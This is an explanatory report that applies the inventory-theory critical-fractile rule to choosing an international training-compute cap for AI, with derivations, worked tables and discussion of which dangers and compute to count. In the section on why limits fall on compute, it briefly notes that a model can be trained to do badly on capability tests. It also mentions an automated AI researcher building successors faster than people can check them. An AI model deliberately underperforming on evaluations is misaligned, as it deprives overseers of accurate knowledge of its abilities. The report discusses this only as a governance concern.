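# Setting a training-compute cap by the critical-fractile rule when errors in each direction cost different amounts

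## The problem of setting a training-compute cap without knowing where danger begins

A training-compute cap limits how many computing operations anyone may use to train an AI model. Researchers have proposed such a cap as the core of an international agreement because they expect that a large enough training run will one day produce a system too dangerous to build. A team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, has drafted an agreement that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and the institute's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains why the team chose that threshold. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes the hardware controls, chip tracking and trade rules that a worldwide "pause button" would need. Existing law is less strict. Under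 the European Union's AI Act, a developer whose model crosses a compute threshold may still train it but takes on extra duties, such as testing the model and reporting serious incidents, as the law-journal article *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* explains.

A treaty that caps training compute must set a number, and the right number depends on how much compute it takes to train a dangerous system, which nobody knows. The critical-fractile rule, which comes from inventory theory (the study of how much stock to hold), chooses a number based on probabilities for the unknown quantity and the relative harm of guessing too high or too low.

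### Counting compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single calculations, such as additions or multiplications, on numbers that may have a fractional part. FLOP/s, which some authors write as FLOPS, measures speed in operations per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* likens FLOP to the distance a car has travelled. A slow chip running for a year can perform as many operations as a fast one running for a week, and a cap on training compute limits the total number of operations.

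The counts run to 25 digits and more, so people write them as powers of ten. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴. The log10 scale keeps only the exponent, so 10²⁴ FLOP becomes 24, DeepSeek-R1 is at 24.6 and GPT-4 is at 25.3. Each step up the scale is a factor of ten, or an order of magnitude. Between 2010 and 2024, the training compute of notable models grew four- to fivefold a year, which is one step every eighteen months or so. The scale suits a quantity on which informed people can differ by a factor of a thousand.

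### Why the limit falls on compute

MIRI prefers a limit on training compute to a limit on capability. A capability limit could directly forbid the systems people worry about, such as those that can design a biological weapon or carry out AI research on their own. But developers learn what a model can do by testing it after training, and MIRI argues that by then it may be too late to contain a dangerous one. Testing at intervals during training would shorten the delay but not remove it, since each test needs a model that already exists.

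It is also far harder to prove that a model lacks an ability than to show that it has one, partly because users keep finding prompts and tools that draw out new ones. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out that evaluators with different methods can reach different verdicts on the same model, and that a developer who knows the test can train a model to do badly on it. Al Ramiah and colleagues add that tests for dangerous capabilities miss kinds of failure that nobody has thought of.

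Developers have to arrange the chips and time for a training run before the model exists, and they already estimate the run's compute as part of planning it. An inspector can do the same arithmetic by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and running time. MIRI calculates that sixteen H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, would need 730 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so a thousand would need about twelve days. Some of the necessary records already exist because cloud companies bill customers by the chip-hour. A government can therefore refuse a training run, or stop it partway, without knowing what the finished model would be able to do.

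*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reaches a more cautious conclusion from much the same facts. Because compute tracks danger only roughly, the article recommends using it as a filter to pick out models for closer examination. That is good advice for a law that examines models above the threshold, but a cap prohibits them, so no later test can correct a badly placed number. The drawback of capping compute instead of capability is that drafters have to guess how much compute makes a model dangerous, when a capability limit would let them name the danger itself.

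### Danger-onset compute and the two errors

Whoever sets the cap has to guess the danger-onset compute, which is the smallest amount of training compute that is enough to produce a system with a specified unacceptable danger, using the algorithms and data of a stated date. The date matters because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute. MIRI cites an estimate that the compute needed falls by a factor of about three each year. The kind of danger matters because a system that helps a novice make a weapon may take far less compute to train than one that can replace a research laboratory.

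Arithmetic in GPT-3 is a harmless example of an onset. OpenAI's smaller GPT-3 models scored close to zero on addition, subtraction and multiplication, but at about 2 × 10²² FLOP of training compute, scores jumped well above chance. If arithmetic were dangerous, that figure would be the danger-onset compute. Some researchers argue that such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, which hides smooth improvement in the underlying skill. They may be right, but someone who had seen only the smaller models' scores would still have had little basis for predicting the jump.

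Nobody knows how much training compute it takes to produce the dangers that worry treaty drafters. Companies can use scaling laws, fitted to small training runs, to predict a larger model's error rate in guessing the next piece of text. But MIRI notes that this error rate means little until someone links it to what the model can do in the world, and that the laws hold only while algorithms and data quality stay fixed.

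Suppose that danger-onset compute is 10²⁷ FLOP, but nobody knows it. If negotiators set the cap at 10²⁵ FLOP, they undershoot. The cap stops a laboratory from using 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model for finding new drugs, although the model would have been safe, and patients go without any drugs it would have found. If negotiators set the cap at 10²⁸ FLOP, they overshoot. A company can then legally use 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP to train a model, and that model can guide an amateur through making a pathogen.

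MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the correct decision is to slam on the brakes. The comparison is a persuasive argument for erring on the side of caution, but it is less help in deciding how low to set the cap. Caps of 10²⁴ and 10²⁰ FLOP would both count as braking, and the potential benefits of more capable AI are some reason to prefer the higher one. MIRI accepts that a cap set too low would give up a huge amount of value. Choosing a number requires estimates of how likely danger is to begin at each level of compute and how much would be lost by setting the cap too low.

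### Probabilities and percentiles

A probability distribution describes how likely each value is. If we list a hundred equally likely values of danger-onset compute from smallest to largest, ten lie at or below the 10th percentile and fifty lie at or below the 50th, also called the median.

As an illustration, the compute level at which danger begins might follow a normal distribution on the log10 scale, with its centre at 28 and a standard deviation of 2. About two thirds of the probability then lies within one standard deviation of the centre, between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ FLOP, and about 2% lies below 10²⁴. A cap of 10²⁶ FLOP sits at about the 16th percentile, so there is about a 16% chance that danger begins below the cap and that the treaty permits dangerous training runs. In general, the percentile chosen for the cap is the probability that the cap is too high.

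### The newsvendor's problem

A newspaper seller has to buy the day's papers in the morning, before knowing how many customers will come. The seller loses the purchase price, less any refund, on each unsold copy, and loses the profit on a sale for each customer who comes after the papers run out. These two losses are seldom equal. If they were, the seller would do best to order the median of demand, an amount as likely to be too large as too small.

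*Newsvendor Inventory Problem*, a set of MIT OpenCourseWare teaching notes, describes a gift shop that orders Christmas ornaments in July. Each ornament bears the year's date, costs the shop $55, and sells for $80 before Christmas or $40 in January. The shop therefore misses out on $25 of profit for each ornament it is short and loses $15 on each one left over. The owner estimates a 20% chance of demand for five ornaments, 25% for six, 30% for seven and 25% for eight.

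A seventh ornament has a 55% chance of selling before Christmas, so the expected gain from buying it is 55% of $25, or $13.75, and the expected loss is 45% of $15, or $6.75. The shop should buy it. An eighth has only a 25% chance of selling, for an expected gain of $6.25 and an expected loss of $11.25, so the shop should stop at seven. If leftover ornaments were worthless, the shop would lose $55 on each unsold one. The expected loss on the seventh would rise to $24.75, and the shop should stop at six. The higher cost of excess reduces the order even though the forecast of demand hasn't changed.

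Setting a compute cap has the same structure as the newsvendor problem. Porteus (2008), in *The Newsvendor Problem*, describes this problem as arising whenever the need for a resource is random, someone has to decide how much to have before learning how much is needed, and the consequences of having too much or too little are known.

| Newsvendor | Training-compute cap |
|---|---|
| Demand for papers | Danger-onset compute |
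| Number of papers ordered | The cap |
| Unsold papers, when the order exceeds demand | Overshooting, when the cap exceeds danger-onset compute |
| Missed sales, when demand exceeds the order | Undershooting, when danger-onset compute exceeds the cap |
| Loss on one more unsold paper | Marginal cost of overshooting |
| Profit lost on one more missed sale | Marginal cost of undershooting |

A marginal cost is the extra loss from being wrong by one more unit. That unit is one newspaper for the newsvendor and one order of magnitude of training compute for the cap.

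The analogy is imperfect because a vendor can use last month's sales to estimate how demand varies from day to day, whereas the compute at which danger begins on a given date is a single fact with no past record. Its probabilities have to come from judgement, though the arithmetic is the same. A more serious difficulty is that Porteus takes the consequences of each error as known, and nobody knows how much harm losing control of an AI system would do. The world may also get no second chance after overshooting, unlike a vendor, who can open again the next day.

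### From bank reserves to military stores

*Operational Research* (2023), a survey of the field, traces the idea, which is older than the newspaper story, to the economist Francis Edgeworth and a problem in banking. A bank keeps cash for withdrawals it cannot predict. Cash in the vault earns no interest, but a bank that holds too little cannot pay its depositors. In *The mathematical theory of banking*, a paper he read to the British Association in 1886 and published in 1888, Edgeworth worked out how large the reserve should be, using the fact that the sum of many independent withdrawals roughly follows a bell curve.

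The general version came out of Cold War logistics. The historian Klein (2007) recounts in *Rules of Action for War and Recursive Optimization* that in the summer of 1950 the US Office of Naval Research brought the economists Kenneth Arrow and Jacob Marschak to the RAND Corporation, the Air Force's think tank, to study military inventories. The mathematician Theodore Harris joined them. *Optimal Inventory Policy* (Arrow, Harris and Marschak, 1951) considered an organisation that must fix its stock before it knows the demand, and weighed the cost of buying and storing one more unit against a penalty for running out. The critical-fractile rule follows from their equation when that penalty rises by the same amount for each unit short.

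Some earlier writers had chosen an acceptable probability of running out of stock and set the stock level to match. Arrow and colleagues observed that any such choice rests on an unstated judgement of the damage from running out, and they put that damage into the equation. They also recommended that a manager who is unsure of the penalty for running out check an estimate against the probability of running out that it implies. In one version of their model, with a flat penalty and roughly bell-shaped demand, a penalty of 100 times the cost of one more unit in stock corresponds to a 0.3% chance of running out, and a penalty of ten times that cost corresponds to a 5% chance.

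"Optimal Inventory Policy" deals mostly with shortage. It quotes Richard III, who offered his kingdom for a horse, to show how high the penalty for running out can be. A high penalty is a reason to hold more stock than the expected demand. With a compute cap, the more harmful error is probably setting it too high, so the same reasoning favors a lower cap.

### The rule for a cap

The rule places the cap at the percentile of danger-onset compute equal to the marginal cost of undershooting divided by the sum of the marginal costs of undershooting and overshooting. If overshooting by one more order of magnitude does nine times as much harm as undershooting by one more, the fraction is one tenth, and the cap belongs at the 10th percentile. Lecture notes from the Kellogg School of Management call this fraction the critical fractile. MIT OpenCourseWare uses the same name for the opposite fraction,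 with the cost of excess in the numerator, so anyone comparing textbooks should check which fraction the term refers to. A search found no published use of the rule for a compute cap, and the application here is this report's own.

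## Deriving the rule and calculating a first cap

Let c be the cap and D the training compute at which danger begins, both on the log10 scale. Let a be the marginal cost of undershooting and b the marginal cost of overshooting, each per order of magnitude, and let R = b/a be the cost ratio. The loss is a × (D − c) if danger begins above the cap and b × (c − D) if it begins below. Both losses are linear, so the third order of magnitude of overshoot adds as much harm as the first. If the harm from overshooting accelerates instead, the best cap is lower.

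The aim is to minimise the expected loss, which is the average loss over all possible values of D, weighted by their probabilities:

L(c) = a × E[max(D − c, 0)] + b × E[max(c − D, 0)]

E stands for the weighted average, and max(D − c, 0) is the size of the undershoot, or zero if the cap is not too low. F(c) is the probability that danger begins at or below c.

### Raising the cap by one small step

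Suppose negotiators raise the cap from c to c + h, where h is a tiny fraction of an order of magnitude. If danger begins above the new cap, the undershoot shrinks by h and the loss falls by ah. If danger begins below the old cap, the overshoot grows by h and the loss rises by bh. Danger could also begin in the sliver between the two caps. The chance of that is roughly proportional to h, and the loss then changes by no more than a multiple of h, so the sliver contributes something of the order of h², which is negligible when h is small. The change in expected loss is therefore approximately

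L(c + h) − L(c) ≈ bh × F(c) − ah × (1 − F(c))

Dividing by h and letting h shrink to zero gives the slope of the expected loss:

L′(c) = b × F(c) − a × (1 − F(c)) = (a + b) × F(c) − a

The slope is zero where

F(c) = a / (a + b) = 1 / (1 + R)

The last step divides the top and bottom of the fraction by a. The result is the critical fractile.

A point with zero slope could be a maximum, so we need to check the second derivative. It is (a + b) × f(c), where f is the probability density of D. Neither factor can be negative, so the slope never decreases as the cap rises. It goes from −a, when the cap is so low that danger almost certainly lies above it, to b, when the cap is so high that danger almost certainly lies below it. The point where it crosses zero is therefore a minimum. Arellano (2009), in the class notes *Quantile methods*, gets the same two derivatives by differentiating the integrals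 directly. *Confidence-based Optimization for the Newsvendor Problem* (2012) states the same formula for inventory.

Negotiators should keep raising the cap until the expected gain from one more small step equals the expected harm, just as the gift shop keeps adding ornaments to its order. Take R = 9 and the illustrative distribution centred at 28 with a standard deviation of 2. At a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP, there is a 93.3% chance that danger begins above the cap. Counting a as 1, the expected gain from raising the cap is 0.93 per order of magnitude and the expected harm is 6.7% of 9, or 0.60, so the cap should go up. At 10²⁶ FLOP, the expected gain has fallen to 0.84 and the expected harm has risen to 1.43, so the cap is already too high. The two are equal, at 0.9 each, where the chance that danger begins below the cap is exactly 10%.

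Negotiators don't have to agree on the absolute size of a or b, because doubling both leaves the fraction unchanged. They can also ignore any loss that the cap cannot change, because adding a term that depends only on the true value does not alter the best choice (Gneiting, 2009, *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*). For example, a world in which danger begins early may be worse in many ways whatever the treaty permits, but those losses don't affect the best cap.

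### The central example

For a normal distribution, the percentile converts into a cap by a short formula:

cap = mean + standard deviation × z

Here z is how many standard deviations the chosen percentile lies above the mean, so it is negative for any percentile below the 50th. The 10th percentile has z = −1.28, so with a mean of 28 and a standard deviation of 2, the cap is 28 − 1.28 × 2 = 25.44. The figures in this table and the other cap calculations in this section are this report's own.

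| Cost ratio R | Critical fractile | z | Cap on the log10 scale | Cap in FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 | 28 | 10²⁸ |
| 3 | 25% | −0.67 | 26.65 | 4.5 × 10²⁶ |
| 9 | 10% | −1.28 | 25.44 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 99 | 1% | −2.33 | 23.35 | 2.2 × 10²³ |
| 999 | 0.1% | −3.09 | 21.82 | 6.6 × 10²¹ |

At R = 9 the cap falls just above the compute that trained GPT-4. At R = 99, DeepSeek-R1 would exceed it by a factor of almost twenty, and at R = 999 it falls below the level at which GPT-3 models began to do arithmetic. These caps are not recommendations, because the centre of 28 and the spread of 2 are only illustrative. But two negotiators who agree about where danger begins would want caps nearly five orders of magnitude apart if one thinks overshooting is three times as bad as undershooting and the other thinks it is a thousand times as bad.

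Raising R from 9 to 99 lowers the cap by 1.04 standard deviations, or about two orders of magnitude. Raising it again to 999 lowers the cap by only another 0.76. The steps shrink because a normal distribution has thin tails, so each further tenfold drop in probability requires a smaller move into the tail. With a fatter lower tail, the same increases in R would lower the cap more.

Changing the mean moves the cap by the same amount. Someone who accepts R = 9 and centres danger-onset compute at 26 gets a cap of 23.44, almost the same as someone who centres it at 28 and sets R at 99. Two delegations could therefore agree on a cap while disagreeing about the cost ratio by a factor of eleven and about danger-onset compute by a factor of a hundred. They could also disagree on the cap while agreeing on one of these inputs. If they know which input they disagree about, they can tell whether to argue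 about evidence (the mean) or values (R).

### What a misplaced cap costs

We can calculate the expected loss for any cap, and the next table shows it for R = 9. The unit is the loss from one order of magnitude of undershoot. The average undershoot counts cases with no undershoot as zero, and the average overshoot counts cases with no overshoot as zero.

| Cap in FLOP | Chance that danger begins below the cap | Average undershoot (orders of magnitude) | Average overshoot (orders of magnitude) | Expected loss |
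|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 2% | 4.017 | 0.017 | 4.17 |
| 10²⁵ | 7% | 3.059 | 0.059 | 3.59 |
| 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 10% | 2.658 | 0.095 | 3.51 |
| 10²⁶ | 16% | 2.167 | 0.167 | 3.67 |
| 10²⁷ | 31% | 1.396 | 0.396 | 4.96 |
| 10²⁸ | 50% | 0.798 | 0.798 | 7.98 |

Capping at the median, the natural choice for a best guess, more than doubles the expected loss. Near the minimum, the loss curve is quite flat. Caps of 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP both come within 5% of the lowest possible loss, and 10²⁵ is slightly better if a treaty needs a round number. Given R and the distribution, there is little point in negotiating over a factor of two or three in the cap.

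Most of the loss at the best cap comes from undershooting. The average undershoot is about 2.7 orders of magnitude, while the average overshoot is less than 0.1. Once people learn where danger began, a cap chosen by this rule will look much too strict in nine cases out of ten, but that won't mean the negotiators chose badly.

### Wider uncertainty

Since z is negative whenever R exceeds 1, a larger standard deviation lowers the cap even if the mean stays put. When R is below 1, z is positive and a larger standard deviation raises it. With a mean of 28, the caps on the log10 scale are:

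| Cost ratio R | Standard deviation 1 | Standard deviation 2 | Standard deviation 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/9 | 29.28 | 30.56 | 31.84 |
| 1 | 28 | 28 | 28 |
| 9 | 26.72 | 25.44 | 24.16 |
| 99 | 25.67 | 23.35 | 21.02 |

In an example from MIT OpenCourseWare, a shoe company loses $20 on each pair it is short and $10 on each pair left over, and expects demand of 500 pairs with a standard deviation of 100. The fraction is two thirds, so the company should order 544 pairs. If the standard deviation doubled, the same formula would give 588. In *On the Effect of Demand Randomness on Inventories and Costs*, Gerchak and Mossman (1992) stretched the distribution of demand around a fixed mean. Extra spread raises the best order if it is above the mean and lowers it if it is below. A compute cap with R well above 1 is below the mean, so extra spread lowers it.

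So uncertainty about where danger begins does not by itself justify a looser cap. If experts become less sure and spread their probability evenly in both directions, the extra chance of an early onset matters more than the extra chance of a late one, because overshooting is the worse error. This depends on the spread being even. If new evidence only makes a very late onset more likely, moving probability from the middle of the distribution to the top, the distribution widens but its lowest percentiles stay the same, and a cap at the 1st percentile need not change.

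At the best cap for a normal distribution, the expected loss is proportional to the standard deviation, so narrowing the distribution reduces the loss. With R = 9, it is 3.51 for a standard deviation of 2 and 1.75 for a standard deviation of 1. Research that halved the standard deviation from 2 to 1 without moving the mean would therefore save, in expectation, the equivalent of 1.75 orders of magnitude of compute that developers could have used safely. This is a fairly strong case for funding such research before fixing the cap, or soon after.

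### FLOP or orders of magnitude

The derivation measured both errors in orders of magnitude. The rule gives the same cap if harm and benefit depend on the compute itself instead of its logarithm, as long as both losses use the same scale.

Let g be any smooth, increasing function of log compute. It could convert c back into FLOP, for example. If danger begins above the cap, the loss is a × (g(D) − g(c)), and if danger begins below the cap, it is b × (g(c) − g(D)). Raising the cap by h now changes g(c) by approximately g′(c) × h, where g′ is the slope of g, and the slope of the expected loss becomes

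L′(c) = g′(c) × [(a + b) × F(c) − a]

Because g is increasing, g′(c) is positive and cannot affect where the slope is zero. The bracket is the same as before, so the best cap still satisfies F(c) = a/(a + b). An increasing function preserves percentiles because it keeps values in the same order. If 10% of the probability lies below 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, then 10% lies below 25.44 when compute is measured in orders of magnitude. Arellano notes that averages lack this property.

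If the penalty for a misplaced cap were the square of the error, the best cap would be the mean of D, which depends on whether D is measured in FLOP or on a log scale. *Variable transformations in consistent loss functions* (Tyralis and Papacharalampous, 2025) works through the logarithmic case, where the best value is the average of the logarithms, converted back to the original units. In the central example, the average on the log scale is 28, which gives a cap of 10²⁸ FLOP. The ordinary average in FLOP is about 4 × 10³², roughly forty thousand times higher, because a few enormous values dominate it. It lies near the 99th percentile, so a cap placed there would almost certainly be too high. A planner using squared error would therefore have to justify the choice of scale.

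### When the two errors run on different scales

The benefit that a treaty gives up and the harm that it permits may not grow in the same way. Suppose u and v are two increasing functions, and the loss is a × (u(D) − u(c)) for an undershoot and b × (v(c) − v(D)) for an overshoot. The small-step argument still works, but the slopes of u and v no longer cancel. Setting the slope of the expected loss to zero gives

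F(c) / (1 − F(c)) = [a × u′(c)] / [b × v′(c)]

The left side is the odds that danger begins below the cap. The right side is the marginal cost of undershooting divided by the marginal cost of overshooting, both measured at the cap. This ratio is 1/R, but R now varies with compute. If R is 9 at the cap, the odds are 1 to 9, which is a probability of 10%, as before. The fractile formula therefore still holds, but negotiators have to solve for the cap and R together.

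For example, benefits might grow by the same amount with each order of magnitude of compute while harm grows in proportion to FLOP, so that R rises tenfold with each order of magnitude. If R is 9 at 10²⁵ FLOP, the rule sets the cap at about 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP under the central distribution. At that point R is about 12 and the chance of overshooting is 7.6%. This cap is half of what a constant R of 9 would give.

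In the opposite pairing, benefits grow in proportion to FLOP and harm grows by a fixed amount with each order of magnitude. With R = 9 at 10²⁵ FLOP again, the equation balances at about 4.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but this point is a local maximum of the expected loss, so moving the cap slightly in either direction reduces the loss. This happens because, as the cap rises, the value of the next step up grows faster than the probability of overshooting. Benefits probably don't grow like that over many orders of magnitude, but anyone who lets R vary should calculate the expected loss on both sides of the answer, as in the table above, before trusting it.

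### Pinball loss and quantile regression

Statisticians use the same loss to estimate quantiles (percentiles written as fractions) from data. Dividing a and b by their sum leaves the best cap unchanged and makes the two costs τ for an undershoot and 1 − τ for an overshoot, where τ = a/(a + b) is the critical fractile. The result is the "pinball" loss, whose graph is a lopsided V. Steinwart and Christmann (2011), in *Estimating conditional quantiles with the help of the pinball loss*, describe it as a well-known tool in both statistics and machine learning. The slope of the expected pinball loss is F(c) − τ, and *The Earth Mover's Pinball Loss* (2021) uses this derivative to show that the minimum lies at the τ quantile.

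The ordinary quantiles of a sample can be found by solving a simple minimisation problem. In *Regression Quantiles*, Bassett and Koenker (1978) extended this approach to linear regression, so that a quantile can depend on other variables. *Canopy Tree Height Estimation Using Quantile Regression* (2026) applies the method to tree heights in remote sensing. In its example, τ = 0.2, the penalty is 0.8 for predicting a metre too high and 0.2 for predicting a metre too low, which corresponds to R = 4 for a compute cap.

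Nobody can run such a regression for a compute cap, because there is no record of past danger onsets. However people arrive at their probabilities, though, the τ quantile of the resulting distribution still minimises the expected pinball loss. A very high R puts the cap far into the tail of that distribution, where evidence is thinnest. Arellano gives the formula for the error in a quantile estimated from a large sample, and observes that quantiles near the extremes are typically less precise. For normally distributed data, the formula implies that estimating the 1st percentile as precisely as the median takes about nine times as many observations, and the 0.1st percentile more than fifty times as many. Judgement is unlikely to do better than data in the tail.

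### Asking experts for the right number

Gneiting (2011), in *Quantiles as optimal point forecasts*, explains that when a forecast must be a single number, the level of the best quantile reflects the relative costs of predicting too low and too high. The paper's examples are the Bank of England's inflation forecasts and predictions of wind energy. Gneiting also reviews the converse result, that a quantile of fixed level is the best forecast for every distribution only if the loss is made of two straight lines, possibly after an increasing transformation like g. The critical-fractile rule therefore doesn't extend to other shapes of loss, where the best cap is still at some percentile, but that percentile depends on the distribution as well as the costs.

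A simulation in Gneiting's earlier paper shows what goes wrong when nobody states the loss. Three forecasters predict a volatile asset price 100,000 times. A statistician who knows how the data arise predicts the true mean each day, an optimist always predicts 5, and a pessimist always predicts 0.05. The statistician wins on squared error, but the pessimist narrowly wins on absolute error, with an average of 0.96 against the statistician's 0.97, and the optimist wins on error relative to the forecast. The statistician loses on absolute error because the median minimizes expected absolute error, and for these data the median is less than half the mean. A statistician who knew the scoring method in advance could have beaten both rivals on it.

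If a treaty body asks experts for their "best guess" at danger-onset compute, one may report a median, another a mean, and a third may lower the answer out of caution. If the treaty body then applies a cost ratio to that third answer, it counts the caution twice. It can avoid this by asking each expert for several percentiles on the log10 scale. The experts then supply only probabilities, and negotiators apply the cost ratio once, when they choose which percentile to use.

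## Deciding which danger and which compute the cap refers to

Applying the critical-fractile rule requires fixed definitions of "danger" and "compute". Two experts asked for the 10th percentile of danger-onset compute may have different dangers in mind, such as a chatbot that helps an amateur grow a virus and a machine that can outwit every government. They may also count compute differently, with one including only the operations that train a model on text and the other adding reinforcement learning and a year of experiments. Their answers could differ by several orders of magnitude even if they agree completely about what AI will be able to do.

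### Which danger

Models can probably start to help with biological weapons at relatively low training compute, because much of the relevant knowledge is already in print and a model only has to gather and explain it. But a model that talks a novice through a published protocol may take far less compute to train than one that helps a trained virologist design something new, so the treaty has to specify who gets the help and what they could not have done without it.

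An automated AI researcher is a system that can do the work of an AI laboratory's staff. The worry is that it would build better successors faster than people could check them. It may be hard to tell when this danger has begun, even inside the laboratory. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined confidential evidence at Anthropic, the company behind Claude, for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and researchers at both organisations remained quite unsure how to interpret it. A treaty that names this danger therefore needs a countable measure of when it begins. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, and drafters could define the onset as the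 point where that share passes an agreed figure.

Superintelligence, meaning a system far better than people at almost all intellectual work, may not need a larger training run than the automated researcher does, even though it would presumably take the most compute to train with today's methods. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think it plausible that existing models need only more of the later stages of training to become superhuman AI researchers. They think those researchers could then most likely build smarter systems despite a limit on the first stage. Danger-onset compute is defined for the algorithms of a stated date, and such a researcher would soon make those algorithms obsolete. A treaty meant to prevent superintelligence should therefore probably base its cap on the compute needed to train the automated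 researcher.

The choice matters a great deal to the number. Suppose one delegation fears biological weapons and centres their onset at 26 on the log10 scale, while another fears only superintelligence and centres its onset at 32. With a standard deviation of 2 and a cost ratio of 9 for both, the rule gives caps of about 3 × 10²³ and 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. (These caps, like the others in this section, are worked here from illustrative inputs.)

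Some harms have no compute threshold that a cap could stay below. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, sort the risks from leading AI companies into misuse, unintended behaviour, poor information security and social effects such as addiction to AI. Thieves can steal a small model as well as a large one, and people can grow dependent on either. Brundage and colleagues also define "frontier" systems by performance, as those no more than a year behind the best. This definition is sensible for deciding whom to audit, but it wouldn't work for a cap because the boundary would rise as the best systems improved.

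### When a treaty covers several dangers

A treaty that covers several dangers has to stay below whichever begins first, so the relevant onset is the lowest one. Take a system that can carry out destructive cyberattacks unaided, with an onset centred at 28, and an automated researcher, with an onset centred at 29. Both have a standard deviation of 2. If the two onsets are independent, the chance that neither has begun by a cap c is the product of the separate chances, so

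F(c) = 1 − (1 − F₁(c)) × (1 − F₂(c))

where F₁ and F₂ are the probabilities that each danger begins at or below c. For the cyberattack danger alone, a cost ratio of 9 puts the cap at 25.44. The automated researcher has a 3.8% chance of beginning below that level, which raises the combined chance from 10% to 13.4%. To bring it back to 10%, negotiators have to lower the cap to 25.13, or about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Adding a danger that probably begins ten times higher has halved the cap.

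The onsets are unlikely to be independent, because both dangers arrive early if training turns compute into general ability more efficiently than people expect. With a correlation of 0.5, the cap is about 25.2. With a perfect correlation, the automated-researcher danger always begins one order of magnitude after the cyberattack danger, so it never comes first and the cap stays at 25.44. The chance that at least one danger has begun can't exceed the sum of the two separate chances, so the cap can't fall below 25.11 under any pattern of dependence.

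Correlation matters more when the list is long. Five independent dangers, each centred at 28, would lower the cap to 23.9, but it stays at 25.4 if the five are one danger described in five ways. A treaty body that collects a separate distribution for each item and multiplies them as if they were independent would therefore get a lower cap just by splitting its list more finely. It would do better to ask experts for the compute at which they expect the first danger on the list to begin, since their answers would then account for the overlap.

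Using the lowest onset also treats every danger as equally harmful, and they may not be. Let the cyberattack danger have a marginal cost of overshooting 9 times that of undershooting, and let superintelligence, centred at 32, have one 999 times as large. At the best cap, the expected harm from both dangers together equals the expected benefit:

9 × F₁(c) + 999 × F₂(c) = 1 − F(c)

F₂ now refers to superintelligence. The two sides balance at about 25.1, where the chance that superintelligence has begun is below 0.03%. If negotiators left superintelligence out as too improbable, they would set the cap more than twice as high. So a danger can be left out only if its probability times its cost is small.

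### What goes into the count

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a huge body of text. Much of the post-training that follows is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. The operations (FLOP) in both stages are easy to add up, but Epoch AI, a research group, points out that different kinds of training turn compute into capability at different rates. Reasoning models are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Since the first ones appeared in September 2024, the best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index has risen 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for other models. Two models with the same total FLOP can therefore differ a lot in ability if one used more of its compute for reinforcement learning, and MIRI's draft agreement has a separate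 limit for post-training.

Training data matters too. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with combinations of each year's published methods and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data had the same effect as 12 times more compute, and better models had the same effect as 3.7 times more. Their runs were about a million times smaller than today's large ones, so the exact ratios may not hold at the frontier. Still, a treaty that counts operations but ignores training data will treat some very unequal training runs as equal.

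Some of that data comes from other models. A company could run a permitted model for months to write practice problems and worked solutions, then train a new model on them. The operations used to write the data aren't part of the new model's training run, although they contribute to its ability. Counting them would close a loophole, but inspectors would have to trace where the data came from.

Experiments use even more compute. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, March 2026) gives estimates for three companies. For the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, Denain and Wu took research spending from stock-market filings and converted the estimated FLOP of the companies' released models into dollars. They then compared the results with an earlier estimate for OpenAI.

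| Company | Research compute spending | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. Denain and Wu caution that these are shares of spending. Chips sit idle more often during experiments, so the final runs' share of FLOP is probably larger. Even so, if drafters applied the number meant for final runs to all of a company's research compute, they could tighten the cap by roughly an order of magnitude.

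If the cap counts only the final run, a company can search for better methods without limit, and those methods lower danger-onset compute for everyone who learns them. A cap that counts all compute is harder to define. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, look for a definition that companies can't escape by relabeling their work. They accept that it will catch some harmless activities, because they consider it worse to miss a use of compute that speeds up AI progress. Their reasoning resembles the case for a cost ratio above 1. For a cap on single training runs, a reasonable compromise might be to count the compute used for pretraining, post-training and any synthetic data made for the run, and to regulate experiments separately.

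A reasoning model can do better on a hard task by using more compute when it runs, so the same trained model may be harmless on a small budget and dangerous on a large one. Caputo's *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) warned that lawmakers had written rules that assumed AI would become more capable through larger pretraining runs, just as companies were turning to this kind of reasoning. It also cited growing evidence that progress from pretraining might be stalling. The gains of 2026 have overtaken that evidence, but the warning about the rules still applies. Nobody knows in advance how long people will run a model, so run-time compute can't sensibly be included in a training count and has to go into the definition of the danger instead. A treaty could define the onset as the training compute needed to produce a system that is dangerous when someone spends, say, a million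 dollars on running it. A larger allowance would lower the onset, because less training compute would then be enough to make a system dangerous.

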